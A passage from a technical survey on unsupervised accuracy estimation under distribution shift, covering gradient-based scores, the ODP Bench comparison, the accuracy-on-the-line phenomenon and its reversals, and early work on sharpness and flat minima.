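Computing sharpness normally requires correct labels. Methods for unlabelled shifted data instead use the model's own predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels, or a loss that needs no labels. They can then measure the slope and curvature of the loss surface on that data. These quantities are closely related to sharpness, but they vary from shift to shift, so they can be used to monitor a fixed model.

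Projection Norm, an early weight-based method, fine-tunes the network on the shifted inputs with pseudo-labels and measures how much the weights change. A larger change should indicate lower accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested it with one network on all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C (CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage). Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.995 for ALine-D.

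Fine-tuning on every new dataset is slow. In *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations*, Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues instead approximate how far fine-tuning would move the weights. They use a Taylor expansion to bound this distance in terms of the norms of the gradient and the Hessian at the original weights. The loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which needs no labels and is low when most of the probability is on one class. To reduce computation, they use only the final layer.

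The norms are not accuracies, so the method has to learn a conversion. It alters source images with random changes in contrast, colour, position and so on, producing many artificial datasets on which the true accuracy is known. On these it fits

accuracy = w₀ + w₁ · (Hessian norm) + w₂ · (gradient norm),

and it applies the fitted equation to the real shifted data. The mean absolute errors, in points, were:

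| Shifted data | Gradient and Hessian norms | DoC | Average confidence | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of digits | 4.71 | 9.08 | 9.20 | 18.56 |
| Three versions of ImageNet-V2 | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.39 | 6.87 |
| Camelyon17, iWildCam, FMoW | 3.16 | 6.37 | 7.98 | 11.75 |
| Four PACS styles | 2.93 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 18.03 |
| Six DomainNet styles | 6.77 | 9.72 | 10.10 | 10.66 |

These are good results, but they come from only about 20 test sets, with one architecture for each source dataset. Khramtsova and colleagues claim the lowest error on every dataset with several source domains, but on PACS a simple rule that counts low-entropy predictions did better, with an error of 2.16. That rule is not competitive overall, because its error on the three datasets in the third row was 26.94. The results also combine the two norms, so they do not show what curvature adds to the gradient.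 The conversion relies on real shifts behaving like the artificial ones. Khramtsova and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations change the images but not which label belongs to which image, so they do not cover shifts in how labels relate to images.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, use the gradient alone. If an input has features x in the last hidden layer, predicted probabilities p and label y, the cross-entropy loss has the final-layer gradient

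(p − e_y) xᵀ,

where e_y is a vector with 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere. With the model's own prediction as the label, a prediction at 0.99 confidence contributes a factor of 0.01 for the predicted class, and one at 0.60 contributes 0.40. Their score, GdScore, keeps the predicted label when confidence exceeds 0.5 and otherwise draws a label at random, which usually makes the gradient larger still. It then averages the gradients over all shifted inputs and takes their norm. A large norm should mean low accuracy. Unlike DoC and ATC, GdScore uses neither ID accuracy nor any other source data.

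Xie and colleagues tested GdScore with three network designs on 11 benchmarks. In the corruption benchmarks, each data point is one type of corruption at one severity, and the network stays fixed. For a ResNet18 (a standard image network) on TinyImageNet-C, GdScore had an R² of 0.971 with accuracy, compared with 0.670 for average confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, both methods ranked the corruptions almost perfectly, with Spearman coefficients of 0.994 and 0.991, so GdScore's gain there was mostly a more linear relation with accuracy.

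The evidence on natural shifts is weaker. On Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects from three sources, GdScore's average R² was 0.608. This was slightly below the 0.622 of Dispersion Score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features. On Camelyon17, the Spearman coefficients are all exactly 1.000 or 0.500, as expected with three data points. The perfect score there is weak evidence, because the paper reports absolute values and a random ordering of three points has a one in three chance of producing an absolute coefficient of 1.

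The confidence cutoff also matters on Office-31, where R² ranged from 0.685 down to 0.114, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10-C, where R² stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for every cutoff from 0 to 0.9. In this study, entropy, the loss that Khramtsova and colleagues use, did worse than cross-entropy on natural shifts when applied to low-confidence inputs. This does not contradict the table above, because the two methods differ in enough other ways, but it suggests that the choice of loss should be tested further.

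### A larger benchmark

*ODP Bench* tests more broadly, covering ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, only two of which contain text. It computes Spearman's coefficient across models for each dataset, so it measures how well a method ranks models, not how well it monitors a single model. Many earlier papers compared only models with the same architecture and found coefficients above 0.95. *ODP Bench* mixes architectures, which makes the task harder and more like choosing a model in practice.

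The same method can score very differently on the two tasks. Xie and colleagues report an average coefficient of 0.97 for Dispersion Score when it ranks corruptions of ImageNet for a fixed network. In *ODP Bench*, its coefficient is 0.58 when it ranks 109 networks on the most severe ImageNet corruptions.

The table gives results for four of the ten methods. COTT estimates accuracy by matching the model's predicted probabilities on shifted inputs to the mix of labels in the source data. "Agreement" is Baek and colleagues' method.

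| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Dispersion | Methods above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 9 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2 |
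| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.78 | 1 |

The main conclusion of *ODP Bench* is that current methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The mean coefficient over all ten methods supports this, at about 0.63 on the four corruption datasets and 0.36 on the other 25. But nearly every method works on NICO++, which is a natural shift, and only two methods exceed 0.7 on the corruptions of TinyImageNet. *ODP Bench* suggests that NICO++ is easy because its backgrounds change the images much more than they change the relation between images and labels.

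The averages also understate the other methods, because one of the ten, an energy score called MDE, has a strongly negative coefficient on most datasets. On CIFAR-10-C its coefficient is −0.83, and excluding it raises the average from 0.75 to 0.92. A score that reliably ranks models backwards is still informative, but a user would have to know to reverse it. Measures such as R² and the absolute value of Spearman's coefficient don't show this problem, because they ignore the sign of the correlation. On the art paintings of PACS, for example, MDE has an R² of 0.88 but a Spearman coefficient of −0.91.

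No method was best on every dataset. Averaged over the 29 datasets, ATC reaches about 0.68 and agreement 0.67, but ATC is nearly useless on CheXpert and agreement ranks the Camelyon17 models in roughly the wrong order. ATC is a common baseline, and some source-only scores are claimed to rank models better. DoC averages only about 0.26, but the benchmark defines it as the change in confidence alone, and leaving out ID accuracy can change the ranking. Suppose the model from the DoC example is compared with one whose ID accuracy is 0.80 and whose confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The second model ranks first by confidence change because its confidence falls by 0.10, against 0.13 for the first. Subtracting each fall from ID accuracy reverses the order, with estimates of 0.79 for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

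*ODP Bench* does not include plain ID accuracy among its ten methods. In *Inside-Out*, that baseline had an average coefficient of 0.71 on Terra Incognita, where the best method in *ODP Bench* reaches 0.44. The comparison is not fair because the pools of models differ, but the gap makes the omission hard to justify.

### Confidently wrong models

Nearly all of these methods rely on wrong predictions having some detectable sign, such as low confidence or disagreement between models. If a model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, average confidence and ATC treat the prediction as reliable. The gradient scores also fail, because the pseudo-label is then the wrong class, so the gradient is as small as it would be for a correct answer, and the entropy loss is also nearly flat. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that mistakes fall mostly on low-confidence inputs. Agreement fails when several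 models have learned the same mistake.

In the CelebA test in *ODP Bench*, for example, the task is to detect blond hair, and most blond people in the training photographs are women. The shifted data consist only of blond men, whom many models confidently label as not blond. No method exceeds 0.7 there, and COTT scores −0.83. COTT's score is probably also low because the mix of labels in the shifted data is far from that in the source data. A perfect model would answer "blond" every time, and a method that assumes the source mix penalises it for that.

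Methods do not always fail on data from a single group. When *ODP Bench* tested five methods on each PACS category separately, their average coefficients were between 0.64 and 0.79. *ODP Bench* attributes the difference to spurious correlations, such as the one between hair colour and sex. That is plausible, but the test covered only methods that do not need a variety of labels, which excluded COTT.

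Checking whether predictions survive small changes to the image does not solve the problem either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studied this for detecting errors on individual images rather than predicting accuracy. On retinal scans, seven networks were right 57% to 66% of the time, yet their average consistency scores under mild blur, noise and similar changes were between 0.93 and 0.95. One of the six changes, a slight rotation, had no effect on these tiny images, which inflates the scores a little. Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency arose because the mix of diagnoses changed. Healthy eyes made up 47% of the validation scans but a quarter of the test scans, and correcting for this change closed about 40% of the gap.

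Kalita and Singh did find cases where consistency helped. In one, they altered images to fool the model, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. Confidence scored 0.37 at separating clean from altered images, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the altered images tended to receive higher confidence. Consistency scored 0.83. It also helped with noisy photographs, but that gain did not carry over to kinds of shift absent from the data used to develop the detector.

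Another remedy is to add a second model that may not share the classifier's mistakes. Li and colleagues use CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on a very wide range of captioned images. They rescale the second model's probabilities to match those of the classifier, combine the two sets of predictions, and estimate accuracy from how closely the classifier agrees with the combination, using a threshold fitted on source data as in ATC. With CLIP, the estimates had an average error of 6.5 points over the 18 test sets, barely below COTT's 6.7. With SigLIP, the error was 7.3, or 5.7 with a fixed rescaling. Replacing the second model's output with random probabilities still gave an error of 8.1, slightly better than ATC, so much of the method's performance on these datasets does not depend on what the second model has learned about images.

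## In-distribution accuracy as a ranking of models

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence for the straight-line relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Baek and colleagues estimate this line from agreement. When models fall close to a line that slopes upwards, the model with the best ID accuracy is usually also among the best out of distribution, and other scores computed only from source data can add little. Later work found shifts with no such line and a few where the line slopes downwards.

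### Thousands of models on one line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same source data, tested each one on held-out source data and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They used more than 3,000 models in all, from convolutional networks and vision transformers to older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

Some of their shifted test sets repeat the original data collection as closely as possible, as CIFAR-10.2 does for CIFAR-10. Others take images with the same classes from another benchmark, add artificial changes such as fog, or reflect a real change of place or time. On FMoW, for example, the source images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018, and a model's OOD score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. The straight-line fits had these R² values:

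| Source data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (repeated collection) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (repeated collection) | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
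| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depended surprisingly little on how a model reached its accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, changing the model size, regularisation or optimiser settings moved models along the line. Training for more epochs, with networks tested after every epoch, and training on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data had the same effect, and R² stayed at 0.99.

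Earlier theory did not predict this linear pattern. It typically bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two distributions. With a distance of 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%, so the ranking of models could change considerably. Mania and Sra, whose work Miller and colleagues discuss, instead explained the line by similarity between models. If a stronger model is right on every input that a weaker one gets right, changing how often inputs occur cannot put the weaker model ahead. The ranking can reverse only if the weaker model is right on some inputs that the stronger one gets wrong, and the shift makes those inputs more common.

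### What the probit scale does

The lines are straight on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each additional percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

Suppose that on some shift every model's OOD probit is 0.5 lower than its ID probit. Models with ID accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% then have OOD accuracies of 30.9%, 69.1% and 93.3%. On ordinary axes, the slope is 1.12 between the two weaker models and 1.78 between the two stronger ones, so the points follow a curve. On probit axes, they lie on a straight line with slope 1.

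The probit transform preserves order, so it does not change Spearman's coefficient or Kendall's tau. It matters when someone fits a line and uses it to estimate accuracy.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which the line follows from geometry. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. An input of class y is a vector of d numbers, normally distributed around yμ with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy satisfies

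Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift multiplies the class centre μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise σ by γ. The same calculation on the shifted data gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. For two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, this cosine is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100,000 dimensions it is about 0.003, so all the classifiers lie very close to a line with slope α/γ.

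The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifiers. If the shift moves the data against features that the classifiers rely on, the cosine is no longer small and can differ a lot between classifiers. Pretraining can also break this condition, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line.

For ID accuracy to predict how models rank out of distribution, the shift must also leave the noise covariance unchanged up to a constant factor. Suppose feature A has class centres at ±1 and noise with standard deviation 1, while feature B has centres at ±0.1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses only A and one that uses only B both have an ID accuracy of 84.1%. If the shift adds independent noise with standard deviation 1 to both features, the A classifier falls to 76.0% and the B classifier to 54.0%. If the shift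 instead doubles the noise variance of each feature, both fall to 76.0%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images. These results are good evidence for one part of a very simplified theory, but they do not explain why only some of the other artificial changes give tight lines.

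### Shifts without a clear line

Camelyon17 is the most important exception that Miller and colleagues report. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this variation, but strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) reduced it considerably. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. A simulation supported this explanation. When the team used near-duplicate CIFAR-10 images to reduce the effective size of the test set, OOD accuracy varied much more.

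The effect of pretraining depended on the dataset. After fine-tuning, ImageNet models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but on a different line for iWildCam, where weight decay also affected the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR images without fine-tuning formed another line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. If a hospital compares a pretrained network with one trained from scratch, the two may therefore lie on different lines, and the one with lower ID accuracy could be better on the new slides.

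### Ranking is easier than estimating

Even a perfect line does not turn ID accuracy into an estimate of OOD accuracy. Take a model with 90% ID accuracy, a second with 95%, and two shifts with different lines:

| Line on the probit scale | Model with 90% ID accuracy | Model with 95% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.9, intercept −0.2 | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| Slope 0.6, intercept −0.6 | 56.7% | 65.1% |

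The model with higher ID accuracy is also more accurate on both shifts. But a hospital that requires 80% accuracy could use either model under the upper line and neither under the lower one, and it cannot tell from the source data which line applies. A hospital with the labelled shifted data needed to fit the line can also test its candidates directly, so the line is mainly useful for predicting the accuracy of models the hospital has not tested yet.

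A tight line can also leave close candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and models scatter normally around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 in probit units. In a varied pool whose ID probits have a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is

0.8² · 0.5² / (0.8² · 0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.985,

about the same as on FMoW. A model with 93% ID accuracy then beats one with 92% on the shifted data about 79% of the time. With 92.2% against 92.0%, the figure is only 56%, not much better than a coin toss. If a developer first discards all but the strongest candidates, so that the standard deviation of their ID probits is 0.05, R² falls to 0.39 with the same line and the same scatter.

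*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports a fairly low rank correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on seven of eight shifted datasets related to ImageNet. The exception is ImageNet-P, which has the mildest shift. The paper's benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, contains 3,000 designs, 1,000 from each of three size classes. The networks in a size class are parts of one large trained network and inherit its weights, so they don't have to be trained separately. On average, their ID accuracies span only 1.39 points, while their OOD accuracies span 3.80 points, and up to 11.85 on one shift.

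A low correlation is expected when ID accuracy varies this little, even if the models lie close to a line, so this result does not contradict Miller and colleagues. It does show that ID accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among similar designs. When the team selected the design with the best ID accuracy at each of 30 model sizes, those designs were generally not the best under a distribution shift.

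Other simple scores were not clearly better on these networks. The number of parameters had an average Kendall's tau of 0.36 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.34 for the best of seven published scores for predicting a design's accuracy without training it. Because the networks share weights, it is uncertain how far the results apply to independently trained networks.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

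A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is a more serious problem than a weak one, because choosing the model with the best ID accuracy then tends to select one that does poorly out of distribution. This can happen when a feature predicts the label in the source data but not in the new setting, which is called a spurious correlation. Using such a feature helps a model during training but lowers its accuracy after the shift.

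Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17. They started with ten copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every starting network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose with more epochs.

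The ID accuracies of these classifiers differed very little, so the team also trained classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of ID accuracies and showed the pattern more clearly. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

The clearest evidence comes from classifiers that a hospital would have no reason to train, because Teney and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to produce a wide range of ID accuracies. But the pattern also appeared on four of five other datasets where they used only well-known training methods. On Waterbirds, whose training images mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land, and on a dataset of scientific papers, they compared the epoch with the best ID accuracy in each run with the epoch with the best OOD accuracy. They found a clear trade-off,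 both within a training method and between methods. In those cases, stopping training at the best ID accuracy loses some OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models they compared. To demonstrate it, they replotted their own Camelyon17 results using only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten starting networks together. The downward pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy.

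The pool of models can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. Suppose a classifier judges some slides by cell shape and the rest by stain colour. Colour gives the right answer on 95% of slides at the training hospitals but only 30% at the new one. The accuracy of judgements by shape varies between models, but for any given model it is the same at every hospital.

| Model | Accuracy by shape | Slides judged by colour | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
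|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 80% | 54% |
| C | 85% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| D | 85% | 40% | 89% | 63% |

Higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy in a study that compares A with C or B with D, but with lower OOD accuracy in one that compares A with B or C with D. Across all four models, ID and OOD accuracy give the same order for three pairs and opposite orders for the other three, so Kendall's tau is 0. All these results are correct, but they describe different sets of models. OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy when models differ mainly in general ability, and to fall when they differ mainly in how much they use a spurious feature.

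This also helps reconcile the studies of Camelyon17. *Inside-Out* found an average Spearman coefficient of 0.67 for ID accuracy on this dataset, using models that ranged from networks that started from random weights to extensively pretrained ones. Teney and colleagues compared classifiers built on the same frozen network, which removes most differences in ability.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

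*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions that can reverse the correlation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy: wrong labels in the training data, a model that fits those labels perfectly, and features that are irrelevant to the task or only spuriously related to it.

One of their experiments trains small networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or not. Colour partly predicts the label, but less well in the shifted data, and the team deliberately mislabels a chosen share of the training examples. They train every network until it makes no errors on the training set. ID and OOD accuracy rise together when there is little label noise, but with more noise, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

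The other experiment uses a version of FMoW in which the region of the world predicts the label. The team fine-tuned more than 400 networks, using five standard architectures and varying the width, learning rate and weight decay. For the noisy version, they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related among networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, but positively related among those that fitted clean labels perfectly. The relation was also positive, though weaker than with clean labels, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels.

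Their explanation is that a model can only fit a wrong label by using details that have nothing to do with the true class. In a linear classifier, these details correspond to weights on nuisance features. Suppose k such features have weights between τ and M in size, and the shift moves them, on average, by γ in the direction that lowers the score of correctly classified positive examples. If the features shift independently with spread σ and no positive example has a score above C, then the probability that the shift turns a given positive example into an error is at least

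1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)),

provided that kτγ is at least C. For example, let τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 50 nuisance features, the guaranteed error rate is 22%. With 100 it is 99%, because many small harmful changes add up. Miller and colleagues avoid this in their Gaussian model by making the shift direction random, so that its effects on different features mostly cancel out.

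In simulations with a linear classifier, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy. With label noise, however, they lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because when a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger set contains more wrong labels for the classifier to fit.

These results show that the positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse, but the conditions were severe. Few developers would knowingly use data with half the labels corrupted, and the reversal in both image experiments also required a spurious correlation that the team had added. Sanyal and colleagues found that the spurious correlation alone did not cause the reversal. The early-stopping result suggests that if a developer suspects many labels are wrong, a model that fits all of them deserves less trust than its ID accuracy would indicate.

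### Does the line reflect the choice of benchmark?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is common partly because widely used benchmarks lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear relationship disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the relationship, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

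Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can have high accuracy on similar images and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If an out-of-distribution test set has the same mix of treated and untreated patients, it won't reveal this failure, and out-of-distribution accuracy can still appear to rise in line with in-distribution accuracy.

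This is a convincing criticism of using such benchmarks to test robustness to spurious features. It is weaker evidence about how often ID accuracy ranks models correctly in practice, because ID accuracy will naturally perform badly on benchmarks selected for lacking the line. A missing line also doesn't prove that there is a spurious correlation, since adding plain noise to CIFAR-10 images weakens the line too.

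*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for failures inside benchmarks where in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are linearly correlated across models. Its method, OODSelect, uses records of which OOD examples each model classifies correctly to search for a subset of a given size on which this correlation is as low as possible. It selects the subset using some models and tests it on others, so a low correlation that arose by chance in the first group should not appear in the second.

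On Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 over all images from the new location but −0.77 on a selected subset of up to 1,000. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it falls from 0.86 to −0.60. The study counts a correlation below −0.3 as inverse, and the largest subsets it found by that standard vary a great deal in size:

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
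| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

ID accuracy can correlate negatively with accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and still correlate strongly and positively with accuracy on the whole set, because a correlation does not measure how much accuracy changes. The losses on a large subset with a negative correlation may therefore be small. Suppose a model with better ID accuracy does 2 points worse on that 77% and 40 points better on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is higher by 0.23 × 40 − 0.77 × 2 = 7.7 points.

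The main objection is that a search for the worst subset will find one if it exists, even if it doesn't correspond to any setting where a model would be used. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that their subsets have recognisable content. On Terra Incognita, they contain partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded images show animals in daylight in the centre of the frame. The evidence is thinner for the X-rays, where one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs makes up 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of the full set.

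Label errors in the shifted data could also contribute, because a better model is more likely to give the true class, which counts as a mistake if the recorded label is wrong. The study finds a correlation near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. This doesn't fully rule out label errors, because weaker models may match some of the wrong labels by chance. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different examples. In the conference version, they claim only that it can be, which fits the evidence better.

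### When to rely on ID accuracy

ID accuracy is a strong baseline when the candidates differ clearly in ability, had similar pretraining, and face a shift that changes the images but not which features predict the label. The clearest example is a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure. Under those conditions, a new source-only score may have to beat a Kendall's tau above 0.9. An R² of 0.99 between transformed ID and out-of-distribution accuracies, for example, corresponds to a tau of about 0.94 if the two are jointly normal.

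Ranking models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy can mislead when the source data contain a shortcut that will stop working. Under any shift, a small difference in ID accuracy is weak evidence of which model will do better. ID accuracy is also a risky way to choose among epochs of one training run if the later epochs mainly strengthen the model's reliance on the shortcut, or to compare models that have fitted many wrong labels.

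A hospital can check some of this with source data alone. It can see how close its candidates are in ID accuracy, ask how each was pretrained, and compare training accuracy with the expected rate of label errors. If it suspects a shortcut, it can rank the models by their accuracy on source examples where the shortcut fails, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube. It cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of or one that works on every source example, so a small labelled sample from the new setting is more useful than measuring ID accuracy to another decimal place.

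## Sharpness as a predictor when the data do not shift

Researchers first proposed sharpness to predict accuracy on unshifted data, and hoped it would also explain why some networks generalise better than others. The main experiments, from 1997 to 2020, led researchers to change the definition of sharpness and to consider it as a predictor for shifted data, but also showed that it was unreliable even without a shift.

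### Flat minima and large batches

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that a model in such a region can be described in fewer bits. Suppose a weight lies between −10 and 10 and can move by 0.1 either way with little change in the error. Then 100 values cover the range, which takes about 7 bits. If the weight can move by only 0.001, it needs 10,000 values, or about 13 bits. A model with a shorter description has less room to store accidental details of its training data, so it should generalise better. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm for finding flat minima gave the smallest generalisation gap on two-class problems.

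In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used this idea to explain why networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data. Training computes each weight update from a batch of examples, and large batches let many processors share the work. The team trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. They repeated each run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

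To measure sharpness, they let each weight wᵢ move by up to 0.001 · (|wᵢ| + 1), searched for the highest loss within those limits, and computed

100 · (highest loss − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)).

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
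| Fully connected, speech sounds | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although training accuracy was similar. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply only in a small subspace of the weight space, about 5% of it in the example Keskar and colleagues give.

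The same table shows that sharpness is a poor basis for comparing different networks. On CIFAR-10, the deep network trained with large batches is about 32 times as sharp as the shallow one trained with small batches, yet it is 7 points more accurate. The size of a difference in sharpness is also a poor predictor of the size of the difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rises by a factor of more than 160, but accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

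Some of the team's attempts to improve large-batch training also count against a simple link between sharpness and accuracy. With randomly flipped, rotated and shifted training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch network still had a sharpness of 469, and the team describes the small-batch values as similar to the earlier ones. Another remedy was to take several small optimisation steps on each batch before moving to the next. This raised accuracy on speech sounds from 59.5% to 61.9%, but sharpness tripled to 928. In four of the six networks, though, this remedy moved sharpness and accuracy in opposite directions, as the flatness hypothesis predicts.

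Changing the batch size also changes the number of weight updates. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the data takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but 10 with the large batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to the small number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. The experiments by Keskar and colleagues therefore show that sharpness and test accuracy can change together, but not that sharpness causes the difference in accuracy.

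### Two weights, one function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They pointed out that networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, and so have the same accuracy on any data, but differ greatly in sharpness.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let f(x) = u·v·x, and let the loss be (uv − 1)², so that every point with uv = 1 is a minimum. At such a point the Hessian is

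H = [ 2v²  2 ; 2  2u² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and 2(u² + v²). The points u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both give f(x) = x. The largest eigenvalue is 4 at the first point and 200.02 at the second. Raising v by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0001 at the first point and to 0.01 at the second, because u multiplies the change by 10.

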